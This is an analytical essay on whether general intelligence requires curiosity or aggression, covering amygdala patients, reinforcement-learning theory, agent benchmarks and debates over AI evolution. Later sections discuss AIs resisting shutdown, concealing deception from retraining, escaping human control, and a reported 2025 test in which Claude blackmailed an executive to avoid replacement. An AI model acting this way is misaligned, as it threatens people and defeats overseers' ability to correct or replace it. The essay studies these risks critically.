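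Some people feel very little fear because of Urbach–Wiethe disease, a rare genetic disorder that can fill the amygdala with calcium deposits. The amygdala is a pair of small brain structures important for fear. Fear can trigger reactive aggression, so these patients lack one of its usual causes.

*Amygdala Lesions Reduce Anxiety-like Behavior in a Human Benzodiazepine-Sensitive Approach–Avoidance Conflict Test* compared 40-year-old identical twins who have the disease with 17 healthy women. The test set the chance of reward against the risk of loss, and the twins behaved less anxiously. *Acceleration of inferred neural responses to oddball targets* describes BG, a woman with the same disease who has lost most of her amygdala on both sides of the brain. She has average intelligence, and her memory, attention, learning efficiency and ability to switch between tasks are normal.

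BG is good evidence that a person can think well with very little of her amygdala, but not that people can think well without aggression, because fear is only one cause of aggression. S.M., a well-known patient with the same disease, feels almost no fear, but *The Amygdala and Politics* reports that she still feels anger. Someone like her could attack a person who insulted her, and a planned attack needs neither fear nor anger. To show that intelligence can survive without aggression, we would need a patient who had lost the tendency to attack or threaten anyone but could still reason normally.

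*A review of neuroimaging studies of race-related prejudice* describes S.M., whose amygdala was damaged very early in life. She can't recognise fear in photographs of faces or draw a frightened face, although she can draw happy, sad, angry and disgusted ones. People who suffer similar damage later in life can still recognise fearful faces. Researchers have therefore suggested that people need the amygdala to learn about fear but not to use what they have learned.

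Curiosity could be necessary in the same way. The patients with damaged basal ganglia learned to talk, count and reason before their injuries, when they presumably had normal curiosity, so their test results can't show that a child who had never been curious would have learned these things. Patients with adynamia, a lack of drive, provide some evidence that this learning requires curiosity, because they have more trouble learning new ways to cope and using the skills they practise in rehabilitation. But they may have trouble because they don't start the exercises, even if they are curious about them. A better test would give patients without spontaneous interest a long course of lessons in something new, with a teacher who prompted them at every step, and measure how much they learned.

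## Whether a mind without curiosity could be intelligent

If a patient with no spontaneous interests mastered something new in such lessons, she would be evidence that people can learn without curiosity. The case for thinking that no mind could do so rests on an argument with three premises:

1. A generally intelligent mind must be able to master unfamiliar environments.
2. Mastering an unfamiliar environment takes exploration.
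3. Exploration takes curiosity.

If all three claims are true, general intelligence requires curiosity. The argument depends on distinguishing exploration, the behaviour, from curiosity, the motive. Using one word for both would make the claim that exploration requires curiosity true by definition.

### A mind with nothing left to learn

The first premise follows almost directly if we define general intelligence by the range of environments a mind can cope with. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI systems on puzzles and games, uses a similar standard. Its *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human.

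A mind that already knew everything relevant might not need curiosity to be intelligent. A creature that hatched knowing how to act in every possible environment, much as the solitary bee hatches knowing how to feed from its cactus, could achieve its goals anywhere without learning anything.

But general knowledge would not be enough. Someone who knows all the rules and tactics of poker still doesn't know which cards the other players hold. If the creature enters a dark room with 20 switches, there are about a million ways they could be set. Even if it knows what to do in each case, it still has to check how they are set. To avoid exploring, it would also have to know every particular fact that mattered, such as where each object is now. Such a mind is conceivable, so the argument holds only for minds that start out ignorant of most of the world, which include every mind we know of.

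A more realistic exception is a mind that has learned so much that it hardly needs to explore any more. Even if it needed curiosity to become intelligent, it might need almost none to stay intelligent. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) describes an idealised agent called Inq that is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn. Because Inq has only a finite amount to learn, its probability of exploring falls towards zero, though it need not stop exploring completely. For example, an agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t would explore about 14 times in its first million steps, on average, and about 28 times in its first trillion. An observer who arrived late would probably think it had no curiosity.

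Test designers also have to account for models that have trained on enough similar puzzles to solve a new one without learning much. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that this happened with the Foundation's earlier tests. Google's Gemini 3 received one of the puzzles as grids of numbers, and in its reasoning it correctly named the colours that the numbers stand for, though the prompt didn't specify which number meant which colour.

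### Learning from other people's exploration

Even if mastery takes exploration, someone other than the learner could do the exploring. In its initial training, a language model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. It isn't exploring, because it takes no actions and doesn't choose what to read. Yet it learns things that people discovered by sailing, dissecting and doing experiments. Wild orangutans also rely on experienced companions to show them which objects are worth handling.

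A mind that learned only in this way could know a great deal, but it couldn't learn what nobody had recorded. Suppose a model had been trained on everything people wrote before 1600. It might find connections that no scholar of the time had seen, but it couldn't find out that Jupiter has moons until somebody pointed a telescope at the planet.

Most facts about a mind's immediate surroundings are also unrecorded. A cook in a strange kitchen has to look for the pans, even if they know every recipe. Similarly, a programming agent, which is a language model that can run commands on a computer, may have trained on millions of programs. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) points out that the agent still begins each task without knowing the particular code it has to work on, so it has to open the files.

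A mind can therefore rely on other people for most of its exploration, but it has to do some itself unless someone is always available to explore for it.

### Why an agent that tries everything comes to grief

The exploration needed for mastery must also have limits. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved that an agent that explores enough to do well in every environment will eventually either destroy itself or lose the ability to do so.

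In their set-up, an agent takes an action at each step and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The value of following a policy π in an environment ν, given everything that has happened before step t, is

$$V_t(\pi, \nu) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_t r_t + \gamma_{t+1} r_{t+1} + \dots\right]}{\gamma_t + \gamma_{t+1} + \dots}$$

Here r_t is the reward at step t, γ_t is how much the agent cares about that step, and 𝔼 is the average over what might happen next. The value is therefore a weighted average of future rewards, and it can't exceed 1. V* is the highest value that any policy could achieve from the same position. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if

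$$V_t^{*}(\nu) - V_t(\pi, \nu) \to 0 \quad \text{with probability 1}$$

in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. In other words, the agent eventually does as well as anything could from the position it has reached. An agent at the bottom of a pit with no way out meets this standard, because no policy would do better down there.

The theorem also assumes that, in the agent's actual environment, no course of action leads to almost perfect rewards forever. Cohen and colleagues call this assumption No Heaven. Under these assumptions, for any event E, with probability 1, either E happens or E becomes inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if, after some point, the agent never again gets a recognisable opportunity to bring it about with even a small fixed probability.

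If E is the agent's own destruction, the agent either destroys itself or becomes unable to do so. The researchers describe the second outcome as incapacitation, since a capable agent in the real world can normally harm itself. For example, an autopilot that can steer a plane can probably also crash it.

A strongly asymptotically optimal agent has to keep trying everything, without end, because it has to approach the best possible value in every computable environment. To prove this, suppose the agent stops trying something forever after n poor results. Some other computable environment would have looked exactly the same up to now, but would give perfect rewards forever after one more attempt. The agent can't tell the two apart, so it would give up in the other environment too and fall short of the best possible value there. One of the researchers had a similar worry as a child. He wondered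 whether he would be able to fly if he jumped from high enough, and although he never tried it, it bothered him that he might be missing out.

The No Heaven assumption matters because an agent that already had perfect rewards could ignore the other environment and lose nothing.

Now suppose the agent keeps getting opportunities to do something that has a probability of at least ε of destroying it each time it tries. Its chance of surviving n separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1%, that upper limit is about 37% for 100 attempts and about one in 23,000 for 1,000.

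Despite the paper's title, this result is about exploration, not curiosity as a motive, so it applies to any agent that meets the standard, whatever makes it explore. It doesn't show that a moderate amount of curiosity is fatal, or when a disaster would happen. Few people would require an intelligent mind to do well in every computable environment. In some of those environments the thousandth jump off a cliff leads to heaven, but a boy who decides not to jump is no less intelligent.

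The theorem shows that a sensible mind has to leave some things untried and accept that it may be wrong about them. A drive to investigate everything would not help intelligence in a dangerous world.

### Letting someone else take the risk

Cohen and colleagues also designed an agent that never explores by itself. They call it Mentee. When Mentee expects to learn a lot by watching, it is likely to let a mentor, such as a person, choose the next actions. Otherwise, it does whatever its current beliefs suggest will bring the most reward. For an agent that doesn't become ever more farsighted, the researchers proved that the probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero. They also proved that for any margin δ above zero, however small, there is with probability 1 some step after which it is always true that

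$$V_t(\pi^M, \mu) > V_t(\pi^h, \mu) - \delta$$

where μ is the true environment, π^M is Mentee's policy and π^h is the mentor's. So in the long run, Mentee does at least as well as its mentor would from the same position, and it may do better.

They tested an approximate version on a 10 × 10 grid. Some squares often gave a reward of 1, and others were traps that took away 30 points at every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise wandered at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee did better than its mentor and better than three agents, including Inq, that explored for themselves until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of its steps.

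These results show that an agent can learn from scratch without doing its own exploring if it has a good enough mentor. They don't show that the agent is safe, because Mentee could still walk into an unforeseen disaster while acting on its own beliefs. The mentor in the experiment also had the most important information from the start. In an unknown environment, the mentor would have to explore too, and would take on the risk of doing so.

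The results show that an intelligent agent need not explore for itself, but they don't show that it can do without curiosity. Mentee's probability of deferring depends on how much it expects its beliefs to change, whether or not the new beliefs would help it earn more. That is close to wanting information for its own sake. Mentee resembles a girl who badly wants to know what is under the bed but asks her father to look.

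The researchers see a parallel with human parents, who try to make a child's world safe to explore, so that she may break an arm but not her neck. This resembles Gopnik's account of childhood, except that the children in her account do their own exploring.

### Exploring without wanting to know

A thirsty antelope explores only to find water, so exploration doesn't always require curiosity. Someone who thinks general intelligence requires curiosity could answer that thirst can guide exploration only when the antelope has some idea of what it might find. To master a wholly unfamiliar environment, a mind may have to examine things that have no foreseeable use.

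Another agent in the grid experiment shows that even this sort of exploration can happen without an interest in information. Its designers gave it no reward for learning. It uses a method called Thompson sampling, which picks one of the environments it considers possible, favoring likelier ones, and acts for a while as if that environment were real. If that environment has honey behind a hill, the agent goes there for the honey and finds out whether it exists. Cohen and colleagues report that, averaged over time, the agent's performance approaches the best possible in every computable environment. However, it isn't a practical machine, and its thoroughness eventually dooms it in much the same way as the others.

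An agent can also explore because it has calculated that the information is worth having. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which an agent chooses between two actions. The first gives a reward of 0.5 at every step. The second gives nothing until some unknown step, and 1 at every step after that. At the start, the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the second action will never give a reward and a 25% chance that it does so from the beginning. The agent weights the reward at each step at 90% of the weight for the step before.

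Staying with the reliable lever has a value of 0.5. If the agent tries the other lever once and goes back if it fails, the value is

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875

The 0.45 is what remains after the agent gives up one step's reward, so the agent should explore. But if the second lever fails at step 100, the chance that it will ever give a reward falls to 1 in 103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, and the agent should never try the lever again. This might be a mistake, since the lever could start giving rewards at step 150. But the agent explored for as long as it was worthwhile, without any interest in how the lever worked.

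Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that advanced AI could destroy humanity, think a very intelligent machine would probably explore without delighting in discovery. They make this argument in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They agree that a mind must investigate new things and that animals probably evolved curiosity because knowledge can turn out to be useful in ways nobody foresaw. But they think a mind that takes no delight in discovery can still gather information because it expects to do better with it.

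Yudkowsky and Soares consider an objection about a patch of odd-looking soil. You have no reason to think the patch matters, so if you relied on calculation, you would apparently walk past it. But if you were curious, you might dig there and find buried treasure. They reply that you can only come up with this example because you already know that poking at odd things sometimes leads to something useful. A mind without curiosity could learn this too, by studying past cases where idle investigation turned out well and working out which sorts of oddity tend to be worth investigating. It might then decide to investigate every strange squawk from the bathroom, but dig up discoloured soil only when digging takes little effort.

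A mind without curiosity might even choose what to learn better than we do. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people long enjoyed the story that Thor throws lightning bolts, while many students find the mathematics of real lightning dull. Human curiosity is much older than science, so it doesn't reliably draw us to the most useful knowledge.

Their cheesecake example shows how much exploration a goal can produce without any love of novelty. Suppose a mind controls a billion galaxies and cares only about eating tasty cheesecake. It can't work out the best recipe in advance, so it might spend its first million years, and a whole galaxy, trying every plausible cheesecake without repeating one. When further improvements became negligible, it would eat the best one forever, with no reason to care about the repetition that would bore a person.

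Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that a mind without curiosity would give itself curiosity if it could. They compare this to opening a car door, which we do to get into the car and don't need to enjoy. Someone who took a drug that made it delightful might keep opening and closing the door and never go anywhere. This comparison is less convincing than the others because we know exactly what opening a car door will achieve, whereas curiosity is useful mainly when we can't tell what we will find.

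Their argument also begins with a mind already clever enough to reason about the value of information. It can look back on cases where curiosity succeeded, but those cases exist because people and animals were curious. So if the argument works, it shows that a mind could be intelligent without curiosity, but not that it could become intelligent without its own curiosity or somebody else's.

### When a shortcut is a drive

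A problem with replacing curiosity with calculation is that no real mind can do all the calculations. The researchers who tested Mentee couldn't compute the expected reward for every sequence of actions, even on a grid with 100 squares. Their agents looked only six steps ahead and estimated the rewards from 1,200 samples. A mind in the real world would face far more possibilities.

A mind with limited time can't always calculate which calculations are worth doing, since that takes time too. Eventually it has to follow a rule without checking whether the rule is worth following. The simulated agents in Singh and colleagues' experiments needed such a rule, and a reward for novelty made up for their missing memory. One could therefore object that the mind Yudkowsky and Soares describe is impossible, and that a possible one would need something like curiosity.

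Yudkowsky and Soares can accept that a mind needs shortcuts. "Investigate strange squawks" is already one, because it saves the mind from listing everything that might be squawking. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* notes that the textbook definition of the value of information adds up the benefits of specific answers, but that a mind that understands the general concept could estimate how likely a type of information is to be useful later. The remaining disagreement is over whether a mind that follows such shortcuts has a drive.

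One way to tell curiosity from a rule of thumb is to make the information obviously worthless and see whether the agent still wants it, as suggested for the raccoons. Suppose a woman digs up odd patches of soil because she has sometimes found coins there, and a gardener convinces her that he made one patch by spilling paint. She is curious if she still wants to know how far down the paint went, but was following a rule of thumb if she walks away.

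This test won't always give a clear answer, because a busy person may follow a rule out of habit for some time after learning that it is pointless, and a habit can turn into a pleasure. A limited mind does need rules that sometimes make it explore without a particular benefit in view. But curiosity is necessary, as the objection claims, only if those rules must keep making the mind explore even when it knows the information is useless. It is hard to see why they must, since a mind that could drop its rules in obvious cases would waste less effort.

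A learning process might still produce curiosity, even if intelligence doesn't need it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI rewarded early on for exploring at random might develop instincts and desires about information. They think these would very likely differ from human curiosity. They may be right, but an inhuman desire for information would still be curiosity in the sense used here. Their claim that machines won't have our kind of curiosity is easier to defend than the claim that intelligent machines won't have any.

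### Whether AI agents are curious

If today's AI agents explore well without curiosity, they directly refute the third premise. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that agents built on language models are not curious. In use, such a model turns the text it is given, called the context, into probabilities for the next word. The model stays fixed as the context changes. Programmers often get it to "explore" by generating many answers and keeping the best, which adds variety but doesn't teach the model anything about the world.

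One proposal is that a curious agent must predict how its environment will respond to its actions, improve those predictions as it observes the results, choose actions partly for how much they will improve the predictions, and keep the improvement after the observations have left its context. An agent with fully open-ended curiosity would also choose for itself what to investigate.

Suppose two agents are studying a new material. One thinks up various hypotheses and tests them in no particular order. The other works out what each hypothesis predicts and runs the experiment that would best tell them apart. Amayuelas and colleagues would call only the second agent curious, and only if it also learns from the result and later uses what it learned.

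Requiring a curious mind to keep what it learns seems too strict. A man with amnesia may forget everything within minutes and still be desperate to know what is in a parcel. Remembering what he learns would make his curiosity more useful, but he can be curious without it.

A bigger difficulty is that a language model may do some of these things internally. Its predictions can improve as its context fills with observations, and Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this could satisfy their first two conditions. They reply that the model still doesn't choose its actions in order to learn. But they say that when the relevant process is hidden inside a system, we should conclude only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity, not that the system lacks it. That conclusion seems right for language models, though it is weaker than their headline claim.

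Engländer and colleagues tested three language models for what they call environmental curiosity, the ability to recognise and investigate observations that are unexpected but relevant. They used three sets of tasks for AI agents and placed a complete solution to each task where the agent was likely to come across it. In two of the sets, the solution was a file called "solution.sh" in the agent's working folder. In the third, the help page listed a command described as returning the complete solution.

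| Tasks | Runs in which agents saw the solution | Runs in which they opened or used it |
|---|---|---|
| Command-line jobs (Terminal-Bench) | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| Fixing faults in real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| Everyday tasks such as managing email (AppWorld) | over 90% | under 7% |

The most extreme case was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on the everyday tasks. The command's description appeared in 97.5% of its runs, but the model used the command in 0.5%.

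This looks like a lack of curiosity, but it may be a fault in reasoning more than in motivation. The solution was useful, so even an agent without curiosity should have opened it if it calculated the value of information. The agents may have failed to realise that it mattered. More reasoning helped gpt-oss-120b, which used 18% of the solutions it saw on the command-line jobs at its lowest reasoning setting and 46% at its highest. An agent might also leave a file called "solution.sh" alone because using it looks like cheating.

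The agents were still fairly capable. Without the planted solutions, gpt-oss-120b completed 40% to 46% of the tasks in each set. So a system can do a lot of skilled work while ignoring surprising things around it, at least on tasks that resemble its training.

Engländer and colleagues think more curiosity would make agents better in general, and some of their results support this. Telling agents to explore before acting raised their success rate by about 2.6 percentage points on the original tasks. The researchers also trained one model on the everyday tasks and another on a broader range, then tested both on the everyday tasks with solutions planted. The narrowly trained model succeeded more often on a single attempt (44% to 35%), but the broadly trained model solved more tasks when given ten attempts at each (69% to 66%). The narrow model had apparently learned one way of working and was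 less likely to find another.

However, when the researchers gave agents a special tool for editing files, the agents fixed more software bugs but became less likely to look at solutions they had found. An agent with good enough tools for familiar work may do better while investigating less.

### Skill at unfamiliar games

The claim that intelligence requires curiosity is about unfamiliar environments, so familiar work is a poor test of it. The games in *ARC-AGI-3* are meant to be unfamiliar. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid of coloured squares and has a handful of possible actions, with no instructions about what they do or how to win. The designers avoided words, numbers and recognisable pictures, and tried to make each game unlike existing video games. Except for some easy opening levels, they aimed to reject any level that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 tries. Ten people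 tried each game, and at least two of them finished it.

The score for a level is (h/a)², where a is the number of actions the AI took and h is the number a typical successful human took. An AI that needs 100 actions where the human needed 10 gets 1%. An AI that beats the human gets a small bonus. Later levels count for more.

When the test came out in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%. The testers stop an AI once it has used five times as many actions as the human, so any level it finishes is worth at least 4%, and a score of 0.50% means it failed nearly all of them. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on the standard set-up, in which a model can carry forward notes it chooses to keep, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. An AI that finished every level with 26% more actions than the human would get about the same score.

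Astra scored 99.9% with a different set-up that preserved its earlier reasoning and condensed long histories. ARC Prize reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Astra turned the games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them.

In the spring, *ARC-AGI-3* argued that AI models could reason well only in domains their training had covered thoroughly. Astra's scores are hard to reconcile with this claim unless it had trained on many similar games, which outside testers can't rule out. If the games were new to it, Astra explored unfamiliar environments well enough to master them.

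That shows exploratory skill but is weak evidence about motive. The Foundation's instructions to the models in March began, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." A model with that goal has a reason to find out what the buttons do, just as a thirsty antelope has a reason to search a valley.

The scoring even penalises curiosity. Suppose a human needs 20 actions for a level, and an AI takes those 20 plus another 20 to look at things unrelated to winning. The AI's score drops from 100% to 25%. The test therefore rewards an agent for gathering only the information it needs, which is what an agent would do if it calculated the value of information.

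We also can't infer that the models of March failed because they weren't curious. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tripled its score when the company let it keep its previous reasoning and condense long histories. It solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first. The settings changed what the model could remember but, as far as anyone can tell, didn't change its motivations. Its apparent failure to explore was partly a failure of memory, as it was for Singh and colleagues' worm-eating agent.

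Astra is therefore the best evidence so far that the exploration needed for general intelligence doesn't require curiosity, but it isn't conclusive. Its training may have given it a desire for information that isn't needed to play these games and doesn't show in how it plays them. To find out, researchers could adapt the tests they use on monkeys. Once a model had worked out how to win a game, they could let it give up an action to uncover a square that couldn't affect the result. Amayuelas and colleagues suggest a related test, in which an agent chooses between actions that are about equally useful for its task but differ in how much they would teach it. A model that mastered new games but never gave up anything for useless information would be a strong counterexample to the claim that exploration requires curiosity. If the model regularly gave up actions to look, it might be curious, and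 researchers would then have to remove the desire and test whether it could still master the games.

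## Whether a mind that did not evolve would be aggressive

Any mind has to find things out somehow, but it is less obvious what a machine would need aggression for. Animals fight because their ancestors left more offspring by fighting, so a mind without ancestors might have no inclination to attack anyone. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued this in 2019, in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*. Their argument has three premises:

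1. Intelligence is the ability to gain and use knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. It does not supply the goal.
2. Animals have an urge to survive and dominate because natural selection gave it to them.
3. AI systems did not go through natural selection.

Zador and LeCun conclude that an AI will pursue whatever goals people set for it, and that it won't want to take over the world.

If intelligence is an ability, it doesn't supply goals. Zador and LeCun compare it to horns, which help an animal fight but don't make it want to. There is also good evidence that natural selection gave animals their readiness to fight. But concluding that a mind that did not evolve would not be aggressive requires a stronger claim, that only natural selection could give a mind an urge to dominate. Traits that evolved in animals can have other origins too, as the wings of aeroplanes show.

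Zador and LeCun also conflate survival with domination, as if wanting to live naturally led to wanting to rule. A rabbit wants to live, but it responds to threats by running away. The mistake doesn't weaken their argument, because if the two are separate, even an AI with a survival instinct might not be aggressive.

### Elephants, orangutans and testosterone

To separate intelligence from dominance, Zador and LeCun compare males and females of the same species. They report that female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy or matriarch, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. This is a good comparison because male and female elephants are presumably about equally intelligent but compete for different things. If intelligence produced an urge to dominate, the females should have it too.

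They chose the elephant species that better supports their argument. African savanna elephants live in families led by a matriarch, so rank does matter among some female elephants. But nobody would explain the difference between the two species by saying that one is more intelligent, so even their case suggests that something other than intelligence determines how much rank matters.

Orangutans are weaker evidence because they live mostly alone. Zador and LeCun say that females don't seek dominance, but a female that never chases another from a fruit tree may be peaceful or may just rarely meet other females.

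They suggest from these cases that dominance-seeking is "more correlated with testosterone than with intelligence". Red deer fit this well, since a stag fights less once his testosterone drops after the rut but is presumably no less clever. But testosterone only helps to explain what sets off fighting in some animals, so a computer's lack of it doesn't show that the computer has no other cause of aggression.

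They add that people who seek power are rarely the smartest. That proves little, because the smartest people are rare in any large group. Stanek and Ones's pooled studies, which found no overall link between aggression and cognitive ability, are better evidence. All this shows that a clever animal needn't be domineering, but it can't show what a mind that never evolved would want, because all these animals evolved.

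### Whether AIs undergo natural selection

Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, denies that AI has escaped natural selection. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023), he uses three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection, and argues that AI development will meet all of them:

- Variation: companies and armies will adapt AIs to many different jobs.
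- Heredity, which Hendrycks calls retention: developers build new AIs from old ones, reuse their training data and imitate their rivals.
- Differential fitness: people will make more copies of the AIs that work best.

None of these conditions requires DNA, and Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers. Internet Explorer lost its users, and Microsoft's replacement uses the same underlying technology as its rival, Google's Chrome.

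Hendrycks then argues that natural selection usually favours selfishness. Male lions often kill cubs that other males fathered, because the mother then mates again sooner. A gene that made lions kind to all cubs would soon disappear. He expects selection among AIs to work similarly. An agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one with the rule "don't break the law", so it will tend to make more money, and companies will copy it.

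However, Hendrycks uses "selfish" for any behaviour that helps an AI spread at the expense of others, whether or not the AI intends it. By this definition, an AI that puts someone out of work can count as selfish, but so can a combine harvester, which isn't aggressive. To conclude that AIs would be aggressive, he would have to show that they would spread faster by harming or threatening others, as the lions do.

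A more serious gap is that Lewontin's conditions tell us that selection will happen, but not what it will favour. The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as the central equation for the evolution of traits, makes this clear. When copies resemble their originals exactly, it reduces to

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}}$$

Let z be 1 for an AI that resists being switched off and 0 for one that doesn't. Then z̄ is the share of AIs that resist, and Δz̄ is how much that share changes in one generation. w is the number of copies people make of an AI, and w̄ is the average of w. The covariance Cov(w, z) is positive if AIs that resist get more copies than the others and negative if they get fewer.

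Suppose half of all AIs resist. If each of them gets one copy and each of the others gets three, the covariance between resisting and number of copies is −0.5 and the average number of copies is 2, so the share that resist falls from 50% to 25%. If those that resist get three copies each and the others get one, the share rises to 75%. Both populations meet all three of Lewontin's conditions, but whether AIs become selfish depends on who makes the copies and what they want.

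### Selection with a breeder

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply to Hendrycks that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In the most Darwinian cases, small variations arise without a plan, offspring inherit them from one or two parents, and nobody chooses which ones survive. AI development is less Darwinian because developers make large changes on purpose, borrow from each other and decide what to release.

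Boudry and Friederich think the most important difference between AI development and natural evolution is that people guide the selection of AI systems. They compare this to domestication, in which people control which animals breed. Dogs vary, inherit traits and leave different numbers of offspring, so they meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. But people often kill dogs that attack humans, or stop them from breeding, so most breeds are friendly. The tame Siberian foxes show how quickly breeding for friendliness can work. Boudry and Friederich say Hendrycks shows that AI meets a definition of natural selection broad enough to include dog breeding, but then predicts the results of unguided selection.

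That objection succeeds against Hendrycks's argument as he states it. It doesn't show that AIs will be gentle, because breeders can also select for aggression, as they do with fighting dogs. Boudry and Friederich accept that an army could select AIs for killing, and they warn against equating "domesticated" with "safe". In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) adds that even rival states wouldn't want weapons that might turn on their makers.

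It also matters how well breeders can see what they are selecting. Dog breeders knew nothing about genes, but a dog can't work out what the breeder wants and pretend to be tame, whereas an AI might. Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI would have to be selfish already to hide its selfishness, so the objection assumes what it sets out to prove. This is a fair answer if selection is supposed to have made the AI selfish, but it fails if an AI could become selfish in some other way.

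Deception could also spread without any AI planning it. Boudry argues in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that AI companies select against deception by retraining models that deceive. But companies can retrain only the models they catch, so any deception that is harder to detect is more likely to survive into the next version. Boudry replies that a truly Darwinian process would need many generations in which deceptive agents beat honest ones, and he is right that nobody has shown this happening.

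In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. They are more worried than Boudry, partly because developers select AIs for intelligence, whereas nobody bred cattle to be smarter than farmers. Boudry answers that chess computers have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. But a chess computer understands only chess, so it could hardly be a threat however well it played.

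Boudry and Friederich accept Hendrycks's fear only for AIs that copy themselves and compete for money or computing power without human supervision. Selection could make such AIs domineering and hard to switch off, which Boudry and Friederich call "going feral". Something similar has already happened on a small scale in a program called Tierra, where simple digital organisms copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, and parasites evolved. Those organisms were confined to a computer. Müller and colleagues point out that if AIs escaped, any imperfect attempt to wipe them out would favour the ones best at evading it, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

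Boudry expects a long contest in that case, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, rather than a catastrophe. He notes that parasites rarely kill off their hosts. He cites humans as an exception, since we drove several large animals to extinction, but he doubts that feral AIs could do the same to us because tame AIs would fight them.

### What a market selects for

Hendrycks thinks competition between companies is already close enough to natural selection to be dangerous. Boudry and Friederich reply that a competitive industry can become safer. Airlines compete hard, but passengers and regulators demand safety. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

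A plane crash is obvious to customers, but it is harder for them to tell whether an AI is honest or would threaten someone to complete a task. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when a market pays for one quality but not another.

The researchers set up populations of 20 AI agents that all ran on the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their written instructions. Each round, every agent did the same difficult sum. Each agent began with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one that had a reworded version of the instructions from one of the five most profitable agents. They never told the agents any of these rules.

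In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer, so an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even. In the other, agents paid 1 unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. An agent that wrote 309 tokens, the average at the start, lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth round. In a third set-up, the researchers replaced two agents at random each round. The table gives averages over ten runs of 25 rounds.

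| | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Where tokens cost money, the agents became nearly useless. The model needs to write out its working to get such sums right, and the surviving instructions, one of which began "You are a silent calculator", told it not to. Nothing in that market rewarded wrong answers. Rewording alone is unlikely to have caused the decline, because the changes under random replacement went in the opposite direction, though those changes could have been chance.

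Real customers would stop paying for wrong answers if they noticed them, so the result applies mainly where buyers can't or don't check. It also concerns bad arithmetic, not aggression. But it shows that Boudry and Friederich's distinction between guided and blind selection leaves out a common case. People can choose which AIs to copy and still get a trait none of them wanted, because it comes with one they paid for. In the same way, dog breeders who selected for flat faces got pugs that struggle to breathe.

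So a market resembles breeding, though often careless breeding. Müller and colleagues argue that this gets worse when anyone can copy and modify an AI, because some users will select for evading filters or for attacking computers. Boudry answers that it is still breeding when many people with different tastes do the selecting, as countless medieval farmers did with their crops. He is right that this isn't wild selection. Whether it produces aggression depends on whether aggression makes money in ways buyers don't see or don't mind. For example, a debt collector might well keep renewing the AI whose letters frighten people most.

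### Hostility learned from human writing

A machine might also become hostile without any selection for hostility. Language models learn from text written by people, who did evolve and have written a great deal about threats and revenge. A model that learns to predict such text learns how hostile people behave.

In tests that Anthropic published in 2025, models did behave like this. Boudry's 2026 essay for Human Progress, *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*, describes one in which Anthropic's model Claude managed email at a fictional company. Claude learned that a senior executive planned to replace it that afternoon, and that he was having an affair. It wrote to him threatening to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the plan. Reagle's *Claude is HAL* describes another test, in which the executive was trapped in a room with dangerously little oxygen and the AI could cancel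 the call to the emergency services.

Blackmail is a threat made to gain something, so the email was proactive aggression in form. Boudry thinks it was only storytelling, with the model continuing a tale of office intrigue as a human author might. The set-up made blackmail an obvious next step in the story, since sympathetic colleagues were mourning the AI's coming shutdown as if a friend were about to die. The blogger chorrocks adds, in *Virtual Intelligence and the Will to Survive*, that machines have fought back against their makers in fiction since Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* in 1920, so that story appears many times in a model's training data.

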